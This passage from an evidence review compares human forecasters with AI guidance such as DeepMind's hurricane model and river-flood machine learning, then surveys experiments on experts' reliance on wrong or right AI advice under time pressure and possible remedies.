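Before AI models arrived, some of the best evidence that forecasters improve on their guidance came from rain forecasts. A WIRED article excerpted in Slashdot's *The Danger of Leaving Weather Prediction To AI* (2022) reports that Novak and colleagues examined two decades of forecasts and found that people were 20–40% more accurate on near-term precipitation than the two most commonly used US models, one of which was the GFS. Forecasters also made statistically significant improvements to temperature forecasts. Novak said they often made the largest improvements in bigger events, which fits the condition above if the guidance is wrong more often in those events.

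A single model is fairly easy to beat, though, because a consensus of models or a statistical correction can also improve on it. Comparing forecasters with the best guidance available to them is a fairer test.

### Hurricane tracks in 2025

Cangialosi and colleagues ran such a test for the 2025 season. They scored the official forecast and each model on the same forecast cycles, so a model could not gain an advantage from having no forecast for a difficult storm. The table gives average track errors in nautical miles. HCCA is a consensus that weights models by past performance and is designed to correct their biases.

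| Forecast | 12 h | 24 h | 48 h | 72 h | 96 h | 120 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Atlantic** | | | | | | |
| Official | 20.4 | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 113.9 | 168.5 |
| DeepMind | 19.6 | 26.4 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 111.7 | 173.1 |
| HCCA | 20.5 | 31.3 | 52.5 | 87.4 | 118.4 | 162.4 |
| GFS | 26.8 | 46.0 | 78.9 | 128.6 | 221.3 | 362.3 |
| **Eastern Pacific** | | | | | | |
| Official | 18.0 | 27.3 | 41.1 | 52.6 | 77.8 | 111.9 |
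| DeepMind | 18.3 | 27.5 | 38.7 | 45.3 | 56.7 | 87.3 |
| HCCA | 17.9 | 26.3 | 43.2 | 57.3 | 81.5 | 121.3 |
| GFS | 19.1 | 30.0 | 54.5 | 78.2 | 119.0 | 159.1 |

How much forecasters improve on their guidance depends heavily on which guidance is used as the baseline. For 48-hour forecasts in the Atlantic, the official error was 38% smaller than the GFS's but only 6% smaller than HCCA's, and it was larger than DeepMind's.

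Cangialosi and colleagues say that DeepMind's model "slightly outperformed" the official Atlantic forecast from 12 to 72 hours. That fairly describes the difference in skill, which at 48 hours was 78% for DeepMind and 74% for the official forecast. The gap looks larger in miles, because DeepMind's errors were 15–18% smaller between 24 and 72 hours. In the eastern Pacific, the two were about equal for the first day, but DeepMind's error was 6% smaller at 48 hours and 27% smaller at 96 hours.

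These results contradict Hogsett's claim in the National Weather Service interview that the official forecast surpasses any individual model. The claim was true of Atlantic track forecasts over 2023–2025 as a whole, but Cangialosi and colleagues' three-year comparison doesn't mention DeepMind's model, which only became available in 2025.

### What forecasters did with the AI's output

The forecasters were using DeepMind's output as guidance, so the two forecasts were not independent. Some of the official forecast's accuracy probably came from that guidance.

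In *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025), written for the Miami television station Local 10, Lowry reports that official track errors in 2025 were below their five-year average, even though the GFS had its largest five-day Atlantic errors in 20 years. Official errors usually rise and fall with those of the GFS. For Hurricane Melissa, the GFS kept predicting a turn out to sea that didn't happen, and its five-day forecasts were off by an average of 500 miles. Lowry thinks the official forecasts probably did better because forecasters had DeepMind's model to counteract the GFS.

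If so, the forecasters were right to discount a familiar model and to trust a new one. It's less clear that this required a person, since HCCA also adjusts for how well each model has been doing, and its five-day error in the Atlantic was slightly smaller than that of the official forecasts. But from 48 to 96 hours, official forecasts beat HCCA by 4–8% in both basins. Over 2023–2025, official Atlantic forecasts had about the same skill as the main consensus models, so the forecasters' advantage over HCCA in 2025 may have come partly from giving DeepMind more weight than HCCA did.

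Forecasters shouldn't be blamed much for finishing behind DeepMind in 2025. They couldn't know in August which model would be the best by November, and DeepMind's model was missing for the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific. Luck may also have contributed, since comparing a dozen models with the official forecast after the season has a good chance of finding one that did better. The 48-hour comparison for the Atlantic used 135 forecasts, but they came from only about a dozen storms, and consecutive forecasts for one storm tend to share the same error.

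The model was also harder to use than the GFS or the European model because its workings are opaque, as James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, pointed out in Freedman's *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*.

### Intensity and rapid intensification

Forecasters did better against DeepMind on intensity. In the eastern Pacific in 2025, the official forecasts had smaller errors than DeepMind's at every lead time, by about 1 to 3 knots. In the Atlantic, the two were nearly equally accurate. The official forecast was a knot better at 12 hours, DeepMind's was up to 0.8 knots better between 36 and 60 hours, and they tied at 72 hours.

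Rapid intensification looks like the clearest success for forecasters. Cangialosi and colleagues found that for 2023–2025, official forecasts had a higher probability of detection and critical success index than the real-time guidance in both basins. This fits the override condition, because guidance often misses rapid intensification and so leaves forecasters many errors to correct. Official forecasts in the eastern Pacific still tended to be too low, but less so than the models and consensus forecasts.

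However, that comparison doesn't show that forecasters beat AI at the task. DeepMind's model began running in June 2025, so it couldn't have been included for two of the three seasons, and Cangialosi and colleagues don't mention it among the guidance for any of them. The comparison also covers only storms that intensified rapidly at some point, so it leaves out false alarms for storms that never did. In the eastern Pacific cases, some consensus and regional hurricane models had smaller errors than the official forecast beyond 36 hours, though there were few cases at the longest lead times.

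Hurricane Erick struck southern Mexico in June 2025 after intensifying much more than the official forecasts had predicted. DeepMind's model wasn't yet available, so nobody knows whether it would have helped. Forecasters had the model by October, when Melissa formed. Freedman reports that about three days before Melissa reached Jamaica, the model made forecasters unusually confident that the storm would intensify rapidly. They predicted it would become a Category 5 hurricane when it had only just reached Category 1, the first time the NHC had made such a forecast.

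The AI model made forecasters bolder during Hurricane Melissa. A score that compares the official forecast with the model would not reflect this, because forecasters get credit only for doing better than the model, not for recognizing that it was right.

### The 2026 season

DeepMind's track forecasts continued to beat the official ones in 2026, according to preliminary scores that Franklin compiled for the Atlantic, eastern Pacific and central Pacific through 6 September. Lowry describes the scores in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). DeepMind's track errors were as much as 30% smaller than the official ones in five-day forecasts. Its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones, and HCCA's were the most accurate.

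DeepMind still led in track accuracy in mid-October, according to Franklin's updated scores, which Lowry (2026) reported in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*. This was its second season in the lead, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

Most of the 2026 evidence comes from the Pacific. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counts ten named storms in the Atlantic, of which only Isaias became a hurricane. WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026) dates that to 7 October, so Franklin's September figures include no Atlantic hurricanes. The eastern Pacific had 20 named storms and 10 hurricanes. The lead at five days could be smaller in a busy Atlantic season, as it was in 2025, when the official forecast was slightly ahead at that range.

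By 2026 the forecasters knew how good the model was, so their limited experience with it no longer explains much of the gap. They may have had good statistical reasons to keep blending it with other guidance. The average of two unbiased forecasts with independent errors is more accurate than the better forecast unless the worse one's typical error is more than about 1.7 times as large. In the Atlantic in 2025, HCCA's error at 48 hours was only about 1.3 times DeepMind's. But hurricane models start from many of the same observations and often make similar errors, which reduces the benefit of blending. On tracks, the official blend did worse than DeepMind alone, so forecasters probably gave too much weight to weaker guidance or moved too slowly towards the better guidance, a slowness that is partly deliberate.

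### Accuracy against consistency

Brennan values continuity, and Lowry explains in Local 10 that the NHC accepts some loss of accuracy to keep its forecasts consistent from one cycle to the next.

How caution affects accuracy depends on whether a shift in the guidance turns out to be real. Suppose a cautious forecaster always moves the predicted landfall halfway from the last official forecast to the new guidance. The table shows how many miles each forecast is from the actual landfall over four cycles. In the first case, the guidance jumps 80 miles off and then jumps back. In the second, it starts 80 miles off, then moves to the right place and stays there.

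| | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 | Cycle 4 | Average error | Total movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief jump: guidance | 0 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 160 |
| Brief jump: forecaster | 0 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 17.5 | 70 |
| Lasting shift: guidance | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| Lasting shift: forecaster | 80 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 37.5 | 70 |

When the jump is brief, caution cuts the forecast's movement by more than half and makes the forecast slightly more accurate, but it nearly doubles the average error and reduces movement very little if the shift is real. A forecaster who could distinguish brief jumps from real shifts would get most of the benefit of caution with little loss of accuracy.

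Cangialosi and colleagues compared the consistency of official forecasts and model guidance four and five days ahead for 2023–2025. Official forecasts were more consistent and more accurate than HCCA and the American, European and British global models. One other consensus was about as accurate as the official forecasts but less consistent. Forecasters therefore achieved their consistency with little or no loss of accuracy, at least compared with conventional guidance. The comparison did not include DeepMind's model.

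In one storm, Hurricane Lowell, DeepMind's track predictions had much smaller errors overall than the official forecast up to 8 September 2026. Lowell sideswiped the Hawaiian islands of Kauaʻi and Niʻihau that month. In the last 72 hours before its closest approach, its track shifted well to the east, which put the westernmost islands at risk of a direct hit. DeepMind's predictions jumped around before they settled on this shift, while the NHC's moved steadily east.

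Franklin thought the official forecast had "homed in" on Lowell's track faster than DeepMind's had. This does not contradict the average errors, because those cover every forecast for the storm, most of them for times when Lowell was far out at sea. Franklin was looking at successive forecasts for the time when it passed Hawaii, beginning five days ahead. Those forecasts mattered much more to an emergency manager on Kauaʻi than the average did.

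Consistency is a weaker argument for the forecaster if a formula can also provide it. Averaging DeepMind's last few runs would smooth its output, with the same kind of loss of accuracy as in the table. The official forecast would have to beat that smoothed version to show that forecasters can tell a real shift from a brief jump. They seem to have done so for Lowell, but that is only one storm.

### Hurricane Isaias

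The NHC moved its forecast for Isaias only part of the way toward the track from DeepMind's AI model, which probably made the forecast less accurate than it could have been. On the morning of 7 October, about two and a half days before landfall, the NHC shifted its track east but left it west of both DeepMind's and HCCA's, according to EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026). The storm came ashore near Destin, Florida, close to where DeepMind had predicted.

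But the forecasters did use the eastern guidance. EconoTimes reports that the NHC issued coastal watches for wind and storm surge because of faster and stronger projections on that side. A watch can cover places on either side of the official track, so forecasters can act on a possibility before they are ready to make it their main forecast, and track error doesn't measure this.

The models also differed on when Isaias would make landfall. Hogsett left the NHC and launched HurriLab, a weather technology company, in June 2026. HurriLab analyzed the ensembles' forecasts for Isaias and, Lowry reports, found that the American and European physics-based ensembles put landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time to within a few hours. An error of a day could leave people still on the road when the storm arrives.

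As Meszaros reported, though, the NHC's blended forecast was better than DeepMind's on intensity. With hindsight, the best forecast for Isaias would have taken its track from DeepMind and its intensity from the blend. Guidance can be wrong more often on one part of a forecast than on another, so a forecaster may do well to follow a model on one part and override it on the other.

Even a perfect forecast of a storm's track and wind speed would leave out much of what people need to know. John Cangialosi, a senior hurricane specialist at the NHC, told Freedman that no AI model can get the track, intensity and structure exactly right "or, more importantly, impacts". The NHC's forecasters may add more value when predicting impacts, but the scores above don't measure that.

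### Floods in California and Nevada

The best recent result for forecasters comes from river forecasting. Tran and colleagues (2026), in a study described by Eos, compared machine-learning models with the California Nevada River Forecast Center's real forecasts for 50 locations from 2012 to 2022, made 1 to 96 hours ahead. Most earlier studies had tested machine learning against simplified models of past floods, which could overstate how well it would perform in operations.

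Forecasters at the center run a physics-based river model and adjust it using their knowledge of the rivers. Their forecasts of streamflow and flood peaks were generally better than the machine-learning models', especially at longer lead times.

The machine-learning models did worse than the forecasters even though they had better rainfall information. According to PreventionWeb's summary of *The value of forecasters-in-the-loop in real-time flood forecasting*, the researchers gave the models the rain that actually fell, while the forecasters used imperfect rain forecasts. This should have helped the models most at long lead times, when a river's rise depends on rain that has not fallen yet. Instead, their accuracy declined faster than the forecasters' as lead time increased. The proposed explanation is that forecasters recognized bad rainfall data and model errors and compensated for them.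 For example, a forecaster who knew that rain forecasts for a particular valley tended to be too high could lower the predicted flood there.

It's uncertain whether forecasters or machine-learning models did better in the first few hours, when people near fast-rising rivers often need to evacuate. Eos says the models could do better at very short lead times, but the PreventionWeb summary says forecasters did better at every lead time tested.

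The study compared two whole systems, so it can't isolate how much the forecasters added to their physics-based model. The forecasters also made their predictions without seeing the machine-learning output. The result is good evidence against replacing this center's forecasters with those models, but it doesn't show whether forecasters would improve on machine-learning guidance if they had it, as hurricane forecasters now do.

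In *Knowledge‐Guided Machine Learning for Operational Flood Forecasting*, by contrast, forecasters were more accurate than the machine-learning model only for the first 12 to 18 hours. That model may have been harder to beat because it combines elements of traditional river models with machine learning and learns the state of a watershed from observations. The two studies also tested different sets of forecasts, so differences between the rivers may explain the disagreement as much as differences between the models.

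Forecasters' success in correcting river models may also depend on how many rivers need attention at once. The University of Minnesota's *AI model could revolutionize flood forecasting* says that manual adjustment can be extremely labor-intensive and is difficult to scale up during emergencies. A forecaster who can carefully compare one flooding river's gauges with radar and correct the model will probably catch a smaller share of the errors when twenty rivers flood at once. An average over 11 years of forecasts could easily hide this difference.

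## Do experts notice AI errors when time is short?

Experts often follow wrong AI advice even when they have plenty of time. It is less clear whether time pressure makes them do so more often. In the most relevant experiment, pathologists abandoned correct judgements to follow wrong AI advice exactly as often with a countdown running as without one, though they gave the AI slightly more weight when rushed.

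### Three effects that are easy to confuse

Suppose a tool wrongly gives a 10% chance of a tornado for a storm that a forecaster, working alone, would put at 60%. Time pressure could do harm in three ways:

- The forecaster accepts the wrong figure more often, say for 20 such storms in 100 instead of 10.
- The forecaster moves further toward the wrong figure, say to 25% instead of 45%.
- The forecaster reads the radar less well, and would have done so without the tool too.

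Only the first two are problems of reliance. If time pressure simply makes experts worse at their jobs, an AI tool might help, because its accuracy doesn't depend on how rushed they are. To separate these effects, an experiment has to test experts with and without AI, both with and without time pressure.

Time pressure can greatly reduce accuracy even without AI. In *The PERFORM Study*, residents in obstetrics and gynecology answered 73.2% of questions correctly with unlimited time and 49.6% under time limits, or 56.5% after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions. An expert who makes a mistake while using an AI in a hurry might therefore have made the same mistake without it.

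Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), who did the pathology research, describe earlier findings on time pressure and reliance as mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, they cite a 2008 experiment in which people depended more on automation under time pressure and a 2022 one in which they depended on it less. *Offloading Score* (2026), which tests a measure of reliance on AI in programming tasks, nevertheless refers to "robust evidence" for a link between time pressure and reliance, and cites the pathology research. Much of the work on this link did not involve experts. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) points out that three recent studies of AI advice under time pressure all gave tasks, such as predicting students' grades or choosing medication, to people with no expertise in them.

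### The pathology experiment

Three papers describe the same pathology experiment, so they aren't independent evidence. Its 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two residents and one other member of pathology staff. Fifteen had more than 15 years of experience.

Each participant estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images of tissue. They first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

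The researchers used a real model instead of planting wrong advice. They had trained it on only one of the three image collections in the experiment. It was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the same side of 25% as the sample's true percentage of tumor cells. They took this threshold from medical practice, where one kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumor cells. If a sample really had 40%, an estimate of 30% was right and an estimate of 20% was wrong. They recorded automation bias when an expert working alone was right, the AI was wrong, and the expert ended up wrong too.

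| | No time limit | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Correct first judgements overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those overturned cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Reliance on the AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The rate of automation bias was about 7% both with and without time pressure. With so few cases, the true rate under pressure could be anywhere from slightly more than half the untimed rate to nearly double it, so the experiment is stronger evidence against a very large increase than against a moderate one.

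The 7% is a share of all 560 judgements that experts made with the AI, including those where its advice was right, so it understates how often they gave in when the advice was wrong. However, the AI may not have caused all 38 reversals. Pathologists' estimates of tumor cells vary a lot, and someone who first answered 27% might answer 23% two weeks later without any advice. The experiment had no group that repeated the task without AI, which would have shown how often this happens.

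When experts gave up a correct judgement, their final estimates were off by 27.8 points under the countdown and 19.4 points without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure appeared to make automation bias more severe. However, they did not test this difference statistically, and errors varied so much within each group of 19 that a gap of eight points could easily be due to chance.

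Time pressure also made the experts slightly worse without the AI, increasing their average error by 1.7 points. With the AI, the increase was 0.5 points. This is consistent with the AI offsetting some of the effect of time pressure, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

In a pathology study, AI advice reduced experts' average error but may have made their yes-or-no decisions worse. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) report in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* that experts changed their estimates to the AI's side of a 25% threshold 67 times. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 introduced one. A weather warning is also a yes-or-no decision, so a weather service that measured only the average error of its forecasters' probabilities could miss this kind of harm.

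### How much weight the experts gave the AI

The reliance score in the table measures how far experts moved from their first estimate toward the AI's. If $I$ is the expert's first estimate, $A$ is the AI's estimate and $F$ is the expert's final estimate, then

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{|F - I|}{|F - A| + |F - I|}$$

An expert who first said 20%, saw an AI estimate of 40% and settled on 30% would score 0.5. An expert who ignored the AI would score 0, and one who adopted its estimate would score 1.

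The increase from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure was statistically significant but small. For the expert in this example, it would raise the final estimate from 29.6% to 30.8%.

Even that may be slightly exaggerated, because the score counts any change in an estimate as reliance. If the same expert had moved away from the AI's estimate, from 20% to 10%, the score would be 0.25. Hurried experts whose estimates simply became more erratic could therefore score higher without trusting the AI more. Rosbach and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate the weight of each input separately. Under pressure, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight of the expert's own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Together, the two methods suggest a real but modest shift toward the AI.

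Experience mattered about as much as the countdown. Reliance scores were about 0.06 lower for each step up the experience scale (for example, from 5–10 years to 10–15). This could also mean that the most experienced experts benefited less when the AI was right.

Stronger pressure might have had a larger effect. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*) first planned a limit of about seven seconds but extended it to ten after people in a pilot test found it too short. The image blurred when three-quarters of the time had passed, but participants could still answer after the countdown ended. Their average confidence barely changed, from 3.65 to 3.63 on a five-point scale. Nobody's treatment depended on the answers, and no other urgent work was waiting. In real laboratories, the pressure comes from the number of specimens, much as forecasters issuing warnings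 face pressure from the number of storms.

In the same paper, when the expert and the AI were wrong in the same direction, experts gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.60 if it was within 15 points of their own, but only 0.43 if it was further away. Experts therefore seem most likely to miss an AI error that resembles their own. Time pressure slightly weakened this bias toward advice close to their own estimate.

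### Cadets identifying aircraft

Future army officers resisted wrong advice better than civilians in an experiment that required quick decisions. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with 702 members of the public in nine countries, all aged about 18 to 26 and with some university education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as their own side's or an adversary's from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation, attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendations were randomly right or wrong.

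In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. As in the pathology experiment, these are percentages of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. For only the trials with wrong AI advice, Kahn and colleagues' statistical model gives rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the difference between the cadets and the public. But the cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice aircraft right, while the public got 52%, about what guessing would produce. People who are guessing have little reason to resist advice. The difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores. However, they surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when most people had heard much more about AI, so training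 is a plausible explanation that this comparison can't confirm.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected right advice from the AI in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. These figures probably greatly overstate the problem, because they count a rejection whenever the AI was right and the participant didn't switch, even if the participant had the right answer from the start. About half of the cadets' 516 trials, or 258, would have had right advice, and 229 counted as rejections. Given the practice scores, the cadet's first answer was probably already right in most of those 229. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

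The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the instructions described the source of the advice as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when the instructions said testing was still under way. In this experiment, the description had no connection to whether the advice was right. The experiment had no untimed condition, so it does not show whether time pressure made the cadets worse at handling wrong advice.

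### Doctors given wrong advice

Wrong AI advice can do a lot of harm even when experts are not rushed. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult diagnoses from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. Half could see the model's original answers, while the other half could see a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

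Doctors given flawed AI advice scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. The advice contained errors in only half of their cases, so their scores on those cases probably fell by more than 20 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors consulted the model, so some in the flawed-advice group may never have seen the errors.

The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice left doctors worse off than no advice would have. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did make this comparison. Correct advice greatly improved their decisions, but wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were alone.

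Radiologists reading mammograms were even more vulnerable to AI errors in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes. The 27 participants believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

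Those drops overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because the correct suggestions probably raised the higher figures. Still, when the supposed AI was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were also wrong more than half the time.

Haste cannot explain any of these results, and giving people more time may not be enough to prevent such errors. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants deliberated longer when more depended on their decisions, yet tended to defer to wrong AI advice more often.

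### When experts ignore advice that is right

Experts can make more errors by rejecting an AI's correct advice than by accepting its wrong advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, when dermatologists were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases and adopted the AI's error in the other 82. But when they were wrong and the AI was right, they accepted its answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases, leaving 1,245 of their own errors uncorrected.

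In a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, fifty doctors had an hour to diagnose up to six cases, and half of the doctors could use a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

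Rejecting correct advice can also be deadly. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the US warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own judgement instead.

### The Copenhagen dispatch trial

Emergency dispatchers work more like warning forecasters than pathologists do. Calls arrive unpredictably, the information is incomplete, and an important decision may take a minute or two. A dispatcher who recognizes a cardiac arrest can tell the caller to start CPR before the ambulance arrives.

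*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of AI alerts for cardiac arrest in Copenhagen between September 2018 and December 2019. A model analyzed the words in live emergency calls and updated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a threshold, the system randomly showed the dispatcher an alert or suppressed it. The main comparison included 654 confirmed cardiac arrests from the 5,242 randomized calls.

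Across all the calls the model processed, it detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests, while the dispatchers recognized 77.5%. But the alerts made little difference. Dispatchers recognized 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%) when they saw an alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when the system suppressed it, a difference that could be due to chance. Recognition took about 1.7 minutes on average in both groups, although the alert typically came 20 seconds earlier.

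One reason is that the alerts could not have helped much. The comparison included only arrests that the model had flagged, and dispatchers without alerts already recognized 90.5% of those. Even perfect use of the alerts could have added only 9.5 percentage points, yet Blomberg and colleagues had sized the trial to detect an improvement of 10 points. The trial may well have missed a small benefit.

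Dispatchers also had good reason to doubt the alerts, because about 82% were false. When dispatchers themselves suspected a cardiac arrest, they were right 56% of the time. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the tool did not explain its predictions, so dispatchers could not easily tell which alerts were correct. Blomberg and colleagues say that, in hindsight, they should have given the dispatchers more training.

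Still, dispatchers failed to recognize 22 cardiac arrests despite an alert on the screen. If they had seen and obeyed every alert in both groups, they would have recognized 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances on false alarms. That is about 28 unnecessary trips for each additional arrest recognized, and would have increased the total number of ambulances dispatched by 2.7%. Many people would consider that worthwhile. The service could have decided this in advance and told dispatchers when to act on an alert, instead of leaving each of them to weigh a probable false alarm against a possible death during a call.

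Experts can also rely too much on live advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a voice assistant that made suggestions while doctors were still questioning a simulated patient, and reported an "overreliance signal".

### What carries over to forecasters

Studies of working forecasters have mostly not measured how much wrong guidance they catch before a deadline. Karstens and colleagues instead recorded how often forecasters changed automated storm outlines, and Cangialosi and colleagues compared official hurricane forecasts with the guidance. The idea that time pressure makes forecasters miss more errors is therefore an inference from other professions, and it would be a mistake to use the pathologists' 7% as an estimate for a warning office.

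Participants in the pathology experiment had no chance to learn from the AI's mistakes between images, whereas forecasters often find out within hours whether a tornado touched down. This feedback should help forecasters learn a tool's weaknesses, but people don't always learn from it. Physicians "struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts AI suggestions", according to the full title of *Doctors vs. Algorithms*.

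Forecasters also work with colleagues, while the pathologists worked alone at their computers. A second forecaster helps most if they examine the radar themselves instead of starting from the tool's probability.

Competing models probably make the biggest difference for hurricane forecasters. The pathologists and dispatchers each had one AI, so nothing else on the screen contradicted it when it was wrong. A hurricane forecaster sees a dozen or more forecasts, and one bad model usually stands out. But the outlier may be right, as it was for Hurricane Isaias, and models that agree may share the same error. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) examines this problem more generally, treating a majority among several AI advisers as a source of pressure to conform.

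Finally, forecasters work long shifts, while the doctors in Pakistan worked on their cases for 75 minutes and the pathologists faced the countdown for only ten images at a time. A forecaster may have to judge a storm near the end of a night shift, after hours of warnings. Fatigue could make forecasters more willing to accept a tool's output, but a long series of false alerts could make them ignore the tool. Only the dispatch trial took place during real emergency shifts, and its experts' main problem was using the AI too little.

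## Can display, timing and training reduce wrong reliance?

People follow wrong advice less often if they make their own decision before seeing it. But this takes longer, and it hardly improved accuracy in an experiment with time pressure. A display that describes the situation seems to do less harm when it is wrong than one that tells people what to do. The evidence that explanations or practice with AI failures help is weaker. Because most of these remedies take time, a warning office would have to use them selectively or before the storm season.

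### Deciding before seeing the advice

Experts can anchor on an answer they see first, meaning that they adjust too little from it. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) suspected that time pressure would make this worse, because hurried people stop adjusting sooner. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, they tested the idea on members of the public, who prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens in an online task.

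Each puzzle listed symptoms and rules that participants could use to work out the best and second-best medicines. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%, and gave a short reason each time. Some participants saw the advice before answering. Others answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. A third group got a random mix of the two, along with some puzzles without advice.

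In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Some had on-screen timers, one of which showed a recommended time of 60 seconds per puzzle. In the accuracy figures, the second-best medicine counts as half correct, and "poor advice" means any recommendation other than the best one.

| | Accuracy, no timer | Accuracy, timer | Seconds per puzzle, no timer | Seconds per puzzle, timer | Poor advice followed, no timer | Poor advice followed, timer |
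|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice first | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |
| Mixed | 73% | 73% | 76 | 54 | 50% | 44% |

When timed, people who answered before seeing the AI's advice followed poor advice 15 percentage points less often than people who saw the advice first. They were only two points more accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI gave poor advice on 40% of puzzles, so the reduction changed only about 6 answers in 100, and not all of those became correct.

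Answering before seeing the AI's advice also took 14 seconds longer per puzzle. At that pace, someone could finish about 22 puzzles in 20 minutes, compared with about 29 when the advice came first. A forecaster with several storms to check would have to decide whether the extra care was worth leaving some unexamined. Hurried people with no AI advice at all did much worse, scoring only 51%.

An earlier experiment with 159 people gave less clear results. Each person alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. In the timed blocks, people who saw the advice first were 72% accurate, took 39 seconds and followed 56% of the poor advice. Those who gave their own answer first were 75% accurate, took 56 seconds and followed 42%, while those given the mix were 65% accurate, took 44 seconds and followed 65%. The timers did not significantly increase over-reliance among people who saw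 the advice first. Swaroop and colleagues noticed that people who had worked under pressure kept rushing after the timers disappeared, which would have hidden some of the timers' effect. Forecasters could likewise keep rushing on quieter days after a tornado outbreak.

Some people gained much more than others from answering first. Swaroop and colleagues split the participants in half by how often they followed poor advice. On hard puzzles with timers, the half who followed it more often scored 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they answered first. On easy puzzles, answering first only slowed them down. The other half were about as accurate either way. This was an exploratory analysis, but it suggests saving the slower method for hard cases and for people who tend to follow the tool's advice.

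The puzzles showed every relevant fact on screen, whereas forecasters rely heavily on prior knowledge. Experts may also pay less attention to advice once they have made up their minds. That would be a serious drawback for people like the Copenhagen dispatchers, whose main problem was ignoring correct alerts.

### Describing the situation or commanding an action

Ice on an aircraft's wings and ice on its tailplane can both cause a stall, but the recoveries are nearly opposite. Pilots lower the nose if the wing has stalled and raise it if the tailplane has. An aid can show the pilot where the ice is (a status display) or what to do (a command display).

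Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, compared status and command displays in a flight simulator. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 approaches. Nine pilots had a status display, nine had a command display and nine had no aid. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, add that eight of each pilot's 20 approaches had wing ice, eight had tailplane ice and four had none, and that the aid was right 70% of the time.

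Both displays helped when they were right and left pilots worse off than having no aid when they were wrong. Bragg and colleagues report that pilots stalled in 30% of cases without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. They do not give separate rates for the two displays. If those rates held across the experiment, the aid caused more stalls than it prevented:

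$$0.7 \times 18\% + 0.3 \times 89\% \approx 39\%$$

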